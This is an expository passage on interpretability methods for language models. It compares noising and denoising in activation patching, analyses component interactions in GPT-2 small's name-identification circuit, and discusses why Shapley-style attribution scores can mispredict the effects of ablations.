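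denoising effect = v(component) − v(none)

noising effect = v(both) − v(rest)

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. In their AND circuit, discussed earlier, each component has a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 10. In their OR circuit, each has a denoising effect of 10 and a noising effect of 0. Denoising alone therefore misses both members of an AND pair, and noising alone misses both members of an OR pair.

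The order of the layers also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as important. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes what the head supplied. Denoising only the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Late components therefore get credit in denoising for work that earlier ones did. A patched component keeps its clean activation even when everything before it is corrupted, unlike a kept component in the earlier value function.

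### The name task

Most of the detailed evidence about interactions comes from indirect object identification, the earlier task of completing "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and co-workers identified a circuit in GPT-2 small, a subset of components that performs this task. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

| Group | Heads | Role |
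|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "Bob" is a repeat and pass on where it occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Matter more once the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the output towards the wrong name |

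The S stands for the subject of the second sentence, Bob. Wang and co-workers found the backup heads only by removing whole groups of heads at a time, guided by what they already believed about each group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the independently labelled heads from that laborious search to test whether interactions carry information about a head's role.

### Curvature times two distances

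Vaidvanathan and colleagues start from an identity that follows from the definitions above:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is v(both) − v(component) − v(rest) + v(none), as before. The terms "natural indirect effect", for the noising effect, and "pure indirect effect", for the denoising effect, come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers who report noising effects often treat them as the effect that passes through the component alone, but by the identity, every such score also includes the interaction.

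Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries the outputs of other components past the patched head. The later layers are nonlinear, and they receive these outputs together with the head's own.

The size of the interaction depends on three quantities:

interaction = (change in component) × (average curvature) × (change in the rest)

The two changes are vectors, the differences between the clean and corrupted activations. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how much the output's slope in one direction changes as the activations move in the other. For the product of a gate and a signal, the curvature is 1 and the formula becomes (g − g₀)(s − s₀), as derived earlier. The interaction is zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts, if the rest of the model does, or if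 the later layers simply add the two changes.

Interaction is harder to see when the two prompts are similar because, under the formula, it shrinks faster than the component's own effect. If the prompts are half as far apart, so that both changes halve, the interaction falls to about a quarter and the component's own effect to about a half, even though the later layers are as nonlinear as before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested part of this on six heads in the name circuit by moving each head's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value while the rest of the model stayed the same. The size of the interaction grew roughly linearly, as expected when only one of the two changes varies.

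They then ranked all the heads in several models by each score and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means one ranking gives no information about the other.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
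| Name task, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task, all names replaced and none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task, all names replaced and none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two rows for the name task in GPT-2 small are the most informative because they differ only in their corrupted prompts. Changing those prompts lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. The very low correlations for the larger models are harder to interpret. Larger models have more heads, and a rank correlation gives the order of the many heads that do almost nothing as much weight as the order of the few that matter. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about the order of heads that have little effect.

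Vaidvanathan and colleagues also warn against testing attribution methods only on artificial models. Researchers sometimes produce models whose true circuit they know by using Tracr, a program that compiles written instructions into a transformer. In 99 of the 129 compiled models in the study, every interaction was essentially zero. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different variables usually just add. A method could therefore perform perfectly on such models and still fail on a trained one.

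### What happens to the heads in the name circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues based their detailed results on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair kept the sentence but replaced all the names with three different ones, such as "After Alice and Tom went to the store. Sam gave a bottle to". Below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. All effects are changes in the logit difference.

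| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
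| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction cancels almost 90 per cent of it, and L9H9 ranks only twelfth by noising effect. L9H6 ranks second by denoising effect but 142nd by noising effect, because corrupting it improves the answer. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, and they fall from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. A search that keeps the heads with the largest noising effects would miss many of the heads that write the answer.

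Ranking by denoising effect fails in the opposite way. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads act almost entirely through interaction. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 does by denoising effect, in 19th place.

The corrupted prompts largely explain this. A restored induction head can help the later heads tell which name to avoid, but the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary" for the name movers to copy. The earlier heads act like a gate on a signal whose baseline is zero, so opening the gate alone has no effect. If the corrupted prompt replaced only the second "Bob", "Mary" would remain and the earlier heads would probably have larger denoising effects. The finding that these heads contribute almost only through interaction therefore describes their behavior on these pairs of prompts.

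Choosing more similar prompts only partly solves the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploratory work, partly because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. When the names are swapped, the two rankings agree, but the noising ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which came second when all the names changed. This makes sense if those heads encode the position of the repeated name, which swapping doesn't change. Their activations then barely change, so neither direction of patching can detect them.

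A head's effect also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but they poorly predict a head's effect on any one prompt.

### From single heads to sets of heads

Researchers usually score heads one at a time and then remove or keep many at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show what this leaves out:

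cost of removing a set = sum of its members' noising effects + one term for each subset of two or more members

Each extra term is a dividend, calculated from the drop in logit difference when heads are removed instead of from the output itself. There is one term for each subset of two or more of the 26 heads, or about 67 million in total. We can find their sum without measuring each one, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the noising effect of each head and the effect of removing all 26. The single-head effects sum to 5.66, but removing all 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the extra terms must sum to −0.91.

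The identity for single heads divides the cost further:

4.75 = 3.51 (denoising effects) + 2.15 (each head's interaction with the rest) − 0.91 (subsets)

The 2.15 is the sum of interactions of +7.25 and −5.10, which partly cancel. The single noising effects came within 20 per cent of the joint effect because these large interactions offset one another, so the closeness is not evidence that the heads act nearly independently.

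Removing all 144 heads, which here means replacing their activations with those from the corrupted prompt, lowers the logit difference by 3.68. Removing the circuit alone lowers it more, by 4.75, and this was also true in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present, since removing only them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

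Researchers often check a circuit by removing everything outside it and measuring how well the model still performs. The fall of 1.44 measures what the other heads contribute when the circuit is intact. It doesn't show that the same heads reduce performance when the circuit is removed.

Interactions between pairs show which heads depend on each other. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeat, removing both heads reduces performance by less than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. The difference ranges from 0.004 to 0.503. This is the pattern of an AND circuit, and it fits the account in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the earlier heads.

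The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads. Without L8H6, the harm that L10H7 does falls from 1.25 to 0.62. In the adding convention, the interaction between these two heads is −0.63. It is negative because L8H6 helps L10H7 do harm, but substitutes in an OR circuit would also have a negative interaction. For example, a gate of 1 that lets through a signal of −10 has an interaction of −10 with that signal, and two components that can each produce the full 10 also have an interaction of −10. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also needs the solo effects, which are zero for the gate and its signal and 10 for each substitute.

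A head's interaction with the rest of the model can also suggest the wrong partner. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which would make sense if they duplicated the name movers' work. Yet three of them have about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are present. The growth is mostly elsewhere:

| Head | Noising effect, name movers present | Noising effect, name movers removed |
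|---|---|---|
| L10H10 (backup) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 (negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The published figures for the eight backup heads sum to 0.45 with the name movers present and 1.51 without them. This agrees with the roughly threefold increase that Gong and colleagues found, but more than half of the growth comes from L11H2, which starts out harmful. The change in L10H7 alone, 1.52, is larger than the combined growth in all eight backups, so even in the circuit that made backup heads famous, a good part of the self-repair seems to come from a head that stops opposing the answer.

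### The Shapley value of a patched head

Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not compute Shapley values, but their figures make it easy to do so for a game with two players, the head and the rest of the model. The head either joins first, which gives the denoising effect, or last, which gives the noising effect. Its share is therefore

½ × (denoising effect + noising effect) = denoising effect + ½ × interaction

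For L9H9, this calculation gives ½ × (2.575 + 0.294) = 1.43. No patching experiment on L9H9 produces an average effect of 1.43. That value is about five times what the model loses when L9H9 is corrupted (0.294), and just over half of what L9H9 contributes when everything else is corrupted (2.575).

Heads with very different roles can have the same share. L10H0, a name mover, and L8H6, an S-inhibition head, both have a share of 0.60. L10H0 is useful in both settings, with a denoising effect of 0.821 and a noising effect of 0.378. L8H6 is useless by itself, with a denoising effect of −0.021, but its noising effect of 1.214 is the largest positive one of any head in the model. Corrupting L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, whereas corrupting L9H9 lowers it by only 0.29, even though their shares of −1.43 and 1.43 suggest that they exactly offset each other.

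Someone who only wants a single list of important heads to investigate could reasonably prefer the average to either score alone. Among the 26 heads in the circuit, L9H9 has the largest share and L5H5 the sixth largest, so heads that write the answer and heads that detect the repeat both rank high. However, averaging saves no computation, because the researcher needs both scores to calculate it and could simply report them.

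The problem is worse for groups. If the circuit is one player and the remaining 118 heads together are the other, their shares are 3.50 and 0.18. The 0.18 averages a benefit of 1.44 and a harm of 1.08, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the other heads hardly matter.

These shares come from games with only two players. A calculation with all 144 heads as separate players would average over many partly corrupted states and could give quite different values.

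### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the gap between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. Their unit is an edge, a link through which one component's output becomes part of another's input. They sort the ways in which a receiving component can combine its inputs into three logic gates. AND and OR gates work like the circuits of the same names above, and an ADDER gate adds up the effects of its inputs. (A logic gate here is a rule of combination, not a component that multiplies another's value.)

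Noising can find every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising can find every edge of an OR or ADDER gate. The method therefore extracts one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compares them. It classifies edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

The researchers tested this on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single edge from an OR gate did very little, but this nearly follows from the definition, since an edge counts as OR only if noising did not pick it out. The results for pairs of edges are better evidence because the classification used only single edges.

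The gates also match the known roles of the heads fairly well. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, AND gates usually join heads from different groups, as we would expect if one head depends on another's output. OR gates almost always join heads from the same group, which fits with those heads being interchangeable.

OR gates help explain why searches for circuits give unstable results. When either of two edges is enough on its own, a search that uses only noising can keep one and discard the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the order of the search or random starting values. Chen and colleagues extracted each circuit 30 times. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 edges for the name task, noising circuits differed from each other by an average of about 90 more edges than circuits found by combining noising and denoising did. Removing a combined circuit from the model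 also did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit captured more of what the model uses.

However, the combined circuits were about as accurate as the noising circuits when used alone to perform the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their contribution mainly theoretical. The numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates also depend on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, and another found far more ADDER edges. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, the comparison mislabels some ADDER edges as AND, so the researchers keep the two circuits about the same size.

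Three categories are also too few. In the earlier cancelling case, both searches would find both edges, so the comparison would label them an ADDER gate even though their interaction is −20. L9H6 could be mislabelled in a similar way, because it raises the logit difference by 1.085 in one direction of patching and lowers it by 0.473 in the other. Recording only whether both searches find a part is much cruder than measuring its effect in each direction.

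### What one circuit can show about larger models

The identity between noising and denoising follows from the definitions, so it holds for any model and any pair of prompts. The name circuit result comes from a narrow task in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. It shows that an interaction in a trained model can cancel or supply nearly all of a head's effect, but it doesn't show how large interactions will be in other models.

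The signs of the interactions were interpretable in GPT-2 small partly because its heads fall into groups with distinct roles, which other researchers had already identified. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that this can't be assumed of other models. If a model spreads a function over many components, each interaction will mix several relationships. Their rank correlations extend to larger models, including members of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but their detailed comparison of interactions with known roles does not.

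In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) studied a model about 60 times larger, the 8-billion-parameter medical language model AlphaMed-8B. They had found 64 MLP neurons that supported its answers to medical exam questions. In an exploratory check, they removed a set of attention heads alone, the neurons alone, and both together, and measured how much each removal reduced the logit difference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one.

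| Removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Heads | 5.557 |
| Neurons | 2.071 |
| Heads and neurons | 5.822 |
| Sum of the separate falls | 7.628 |

Removing the neurons lowers the logit difference by 2.071 while the heads are present, but by only 0.265 once the heads are gone. Shreyas and colleagues describe this shortfall of 1.806 as redundancy between heads and neurons. The label is misleading if it suggests that one can stand in for the other, because removing two substitutes together does more damage than the two separate removals combined. The result follows the same pattern as the 36 pairs of heads in the name circuit, and it fits neurons and heads that lie on a shared pathway. It would also appear if the logit difference fell less steeply as the damage increased.

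The result comes from a single unreplicated measurement with no variance estimate. The interactions in the five other models were 0.36 or smaller, and Shreyas and colleagues decline to interpret them. The AlphaMed-8B result is at most a hint that sizeable interactions between heads and neurons also occur at this scale.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also bears on whether a task has only one circuit. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, but the researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but these edges also helped when the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, so they were less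 specialised than they seemed. A core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. This makes the main result more convincing, although that result covers one narrow copying task and a smaller test on subject–verb agreement.

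Findings about the name circuit are mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount that one group found consistent versions of it across Pythia models of different sizes, while another found that the circuit in GPT-2 small can fail systematically on harmless variations of the prompt. A third group found that the circuits for individual prompts fall into several families. The general roles may therefore carry over to other models better than the exact list of heads. Repeated extractions from the same Pythia model, on the same task and with the same kind of tokens, also gave different edges, so an edge that receives credit in one circuit may be missing from the next.

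## Can shares of credit predict what an intervention will do?

The gate's Shapley share was only half of the amount the output drops when the gate is removed. Three of the invented two-component cases show that no adjustment to the shares can correct for this difference.

| Case | Shapley shares | Output with both | Output after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Gate | 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 |
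| Either suffices | 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who sees only the shares has the same information in every row and so has to make the same prediction in every row. Predicting 5 is right once and wrong by 5 twice. With two components,

fall in output when A is removed = share of A + ½ × interaction

The interactions here are 0, +10 and −10, and the shares don't reveal which applies.

Other ways of dividing the credit have the same problem. Even when v(none) is 0, two components leave three free values, v(A), v(B) and v(both), and two shares can't determine all three. For example, a rule that always adds A first gives v(A) to A and v(both) − v(A) to B. B's share equals the fall in v from removing B, but the fall from removing A depends on v(B), which neither share includes.

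### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result for methods that score a model's inputs. It covers every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

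This kind of linearity is weaker than the Shapley axiom of the same name, because it only concerns models without interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem asks what the scores reveal about how the output changes when one input moves within a small range around its present value. Suppose there are two possibilities: the output rises with the input, or it falls. A user looks at the scores and chooses one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of choosing "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing "falls" when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method,

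specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the small range, and the class of possible models must include models that follow either behaviour inside the range and straight lines outside it. Networks of ReLU units, which compute functions made of straight-line pieces, easily meet the second condition.

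The proof constructs two models that get the same score but behave differently. Here is an invented pair of models with one input, whose current value is 1 and baseline is 0. Straight lines join the points.

| Input | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rising model | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output of the falling model | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Completeness gives the input a score of 5 − 0 = 5 in both models. Suppose the user says "falls" with probability q on seeing a score of 5. The user is then right with probability 1 − q on the rising model and q on the falling one, which sum to 1. With more inputs, linearity allows the proof to construct a separate function for each input. Conversely, the score can change even if the model's behavior near 1 does not. If the rising model's output at 0 were 3 instead of 0, the score would drop to 2.

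Neither model contains an interaction, and the score of 5 correctly predicts what happens if the input returns to its baseline. Shares can therefore miss the local slope even when nothing interacts, but the theorem is not evidence against using them to predict ablations. That evidence comes from the three cases at the start, where shares mispredict the effect of removing components entirely because the components interact.

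One of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples is a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Dropping a criterion is an all-or-nothing change, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The inference is still unsafe, because a cause can have a zero share and still affect the outcome, as in the cancelling case.

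A positive share doesn't show that a larger value would raise the output either. In their 2020 critique, Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a share of +2. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, so any change to x lowers the output. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

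### Does the theorem matter for ordinary networks?

The theorem concerns the worst model in a very large class, and nobody designs a trained network to deceive its users, so a method might do better in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range, then checked whether its score had indicated both which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

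SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The results were similar for ranges from 1 to 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the problem arises in ordinary networks for changes of this kind. It is weaker evidence about ablation, where rankings by Shapley value did identify groups of filters and experts whose removal badly damaged a network.

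The usual methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, but they can fail on other simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline inputs average zero, although the stated result omits this condition. If n is 2 and the only baseline is 0.9, which their stated conditions allow, the signs differ only about 1 per cent of the time. A baseline close to the actual value can therefore make the score a much better guide to small changes.

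In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call any explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees, and gradients are not informative about differentiable functions. Gradients are not a safe alternative to SHAP because a gradient describes the output only near one point, and in a rich class of functions that neighbourhood can be extremely small. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so in practice an explanation's usefulness depends on how much a researcher already knows about the kind of function involved.

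### Measuring the departure from additivity

Researchers can also check how much to trust the Shapley values they compute. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a component is from making the same contribution in every context.

The Shapley residual method tests whether a component A interacts with the others. It assigns a number to every step that adds one component to a set. The number is the change in v if the step adds A, and zero if it adds any other component. If A doesn't interact with the others, some value function changes by exactly these numbers. Otherwise, the method finds the value function whose changes come closest in squared error. The Shapley residual is the difference, at each step, between the assigned number and the change in that closest function.

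For the gate case, the closest value function is 0 for neither component, 2.5 for A, −2.5 for B and 5 for both.

| Step | Change to match | Closest fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to neither | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Add A to B | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| Add B to neither | 0 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Add B to A | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The fitted value for both components, 5, is A's Shapley value. The residual's length is the square root of its summed squares, √(4 × 2.5²) = 5. With two components, this length is always half the size of the interaction. Removing A therefore lowers the output by A's share plus or minus the length of its residual, here 10 or 0. In the additive case the residual is zero, so the share of 5 is exact. When either component suffices, the length is again 5, but all the signs in the last column are reversed. The length alone therefore shows that the share is unreliable, but not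 whether it overstates or understates the effect of removing A.

Residuals for groups are more informative. Kumar, Scheidegger and co-workers compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where every input is 1 in the case being explained and averages zero overall. Every share is 1 in both models, but setting x₂ to 0 lowers the first output by 1 and the second by 2. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, while x₁ and the pair x₂ and x₃ each have a residual of zero. x₂ and x₃ therefore interact only with each other, and their total share of 2 correctly predicts the effect of removing both. A gate and its signal would also have a residual of zero as a pair if neither interacted with anything else.

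They also give the example of a decision tree that estimates the probability that an office is occupied. A light reading of 320 raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known to be 10. The light reading's share is the average of these two substantial effects, ½ × (0.16 − 0.24) = −0.04, which is close to zero because they nearly cancel.

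The main drawback of residuals is that, like exact Shapley values, they require computing v for every set, which limits them to about 20 or 30 components. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) rules out exact residuals for language models for this reason.

### High scores for irrelevant inputs

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and co-workers raise a more basic objection, that SHAP can give a score of zero to the only relevant input and non-zero scores to irrelevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP with abductive explanations, which define relevance by logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

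*The Explanation Game* (2025) explains how to construct the examples. The method starts with a decision tree whose relevant inputs are obvious, then sets the values at some of its leaves so that those inputs score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the examples to regression models with continuous inputs and outputs.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 0 when x₂ is 1 and 4 when x₂ is 0. On an example where both inputs are 1, x₁ guarantees the output and x₂ is irrelevant. The shares depend on how we define v:

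| Value function | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, all inputs equally likely | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Output with absent inputs set to 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 if the set guarantees the output, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the usual SHAP calculation, and it gives all the credit to the irrelevant input. The scores can fairly be defended as a description. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper describes such scores as answers to "why this output rather than the average one?", and knowing that x₂ is 1 helps to explain why the output is below the average of 1.5, because it rules out the output of 4. But the scores don't help someone decide what to change, since changing x₂ alone has no effect and changing x₁ alone lowers the output to 0.

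*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the scores mislead partly because they include sets of inputs that an explanation should ignore. The third row supports a narrower diagnosis, that the fault in this example lies in averaging the output. Its shares come from applying the ordinary Shapley formula to a function defined in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, and they are exactly what the logic requires. The four axioms are therefore compatible with a sensible answer.

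The third value function would be hard to use inside a network, because a few activations will seldom guarantee an output regardless of the values of the others. And it would still divide the credit equally between two components that are both needed for the guarantee.

The problem also arises without averaging. The second row uses a single baseline, as in activation patching, and x₂ gets twice as much credit as x₁, although removing x₂ alone changes nothing. In a network, x₁ could be a component that blocks x₂ when active.

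### From inputs to components

The results about inputs apply most directly to components in one layer. Attention heads in the same layer do not affect one another, so a researcher can set each to its actual or baseline activation independently. If everything that bypasses the heads stays fixed, the rest of the network is a function of their activations. The theorem and the residuals then apply to that function as they would to a whole model.

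The later layers of a transformer do not meet the condition of being piecewise linear, because softmax and layer normalisation are curved. The argument still holds, because it only requires two possible functions that have the same values at the actual activations and the baseline but slope in opposite directions near the actual activations. Smooth functions can also do this.

An intervention's effect is harder to predict when the components are in different layers, because changing an early one also changes the later ones. Suppose A writes 4 to the output, B writes 1.5 times whatever A writes, and the baselines are zero. The output is 4 + 6 = 10.

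| Treatment of B | A's share | B's share | Fall if A is removed | Fall if B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its original activation | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Recomputed from what reaches it | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The output is the sum of what A and B write, but A and B have an interaction of 10 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 6 when B is recomputed. Their shares predict the intervention's effect exactly if B is frozen, but badly if B is recomputed. So even if the logit difference were an exact sum of the components' direct contributions, their Shapley shares might not predict the result of an ordinary ablation.

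Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant of the Shapley value that could use the order of the layers. It averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Here that leaves the single order A, B, which gives A a share of 4 and B a share of 6. Kumar and colleagues object that such results depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies. This objection is weaker for a network because the order of its layers is known. However, A's share of 4 is even further from the 10 that the output loses without A.

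We can apply the theorem to components in different layers by giving each component a weight between 0 and 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention of this kind. It sets each component's activation to the weight times its recomputed value, plus one minus the weight times its value from another prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the component, and a weight of 0 replaces it.

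In the last example, the output is 4α + 6αβ, where α and β are the weights of A and B. The weights can vary independently even though the activations cannot, so they can serve as the inputs in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If the network could be any member of a rich enough class, complete and linear scores for the weights can't reliably show whether turning a component down by 10 per cent will raise or lower the output.

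### Running the intervention instead

The theorem limits only what someone can learn from the scores. A researcher who has the model can also run it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly.

Their simplest procedure for testing whether an output responds to an input is to try random values of that input and check whether any of them changes the output. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, each trial has at least a 0.4 probability of detecting such a change, so five trials detect it at least 92 per cent of the time. The procedure gives no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can move together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

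Measuring the effects of single removals takes far less computation than estimating shares, so there is no reason to predict those effects from shares. In Gemma 2 2B, 235 runs per prompt are enough to measure the intact model and the effect of removing each of its 234 heads and MLP blocks. Estimating their Shapley values took about 285,000 runs in the earlier calculation. Prediction becomes useful for removing larger groups, because there are far too many groups to test.

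Another option is to relax the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness too restrictive and keeps only linearity. A method could then score both the gate and its signal at 10, but it could also still score both at 5, so dropping completeness does not by itself make the predictions accurate.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, a form of mask learning that learns an order of importance for a chosen objective. They point out that adding a constant to every score leaves this order unchanged, so the scores need not sum to any particular total. Their stronger argument is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But an order of importance does not give the size of each effect. In all three cases at the start, A and B are interchangeable, so ranking them cannot show whether removing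 one will leave 0, 5 or 10.

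## Is there a correct share when causes act jointly?

A share that doesn't predict the effect of any intervention could still be true if there were a fact about how much of the output each component caused. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that no such fact exists when causes interact. If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

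Lewontin criticized the use of heritability, the proportion of a trait's variation in a population that geneticists attribute to genes. He argued that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely in a new environment, since otherwise doctors could never treat inherited disorders of metabolism. A high heritability therefore doesn't mean, as some writers had thought, that changing the environment would do little.

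### Causes that add and causes that multiply

Causes that act jointly do have correct shares in some cases. Sober (2010, first published in 1988) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives one force, Coulomb's law gives the other, and the forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 and electricity alone by 7 in the same direction, together they accelerate it by 10, and neither contribution depends on the other force being present.

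Sober contrasts causes that add with causes that multiply. When causes multiply, we can't work out what each produces alone and add the results. In Coulomb's law, for example, the electrical force is proportional to the product of the two charges, so there is no force if either charge is zero.

The gate and signal are in the same position. Their product is the output, so we can work out the effect of any change to either. With a gate of 1 and a signal of 10, halving either one lowers the output from 10 to 5, and halving both lowers it to 2.5. All these results are compatible with dividing the 10 into 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 8 and 2.

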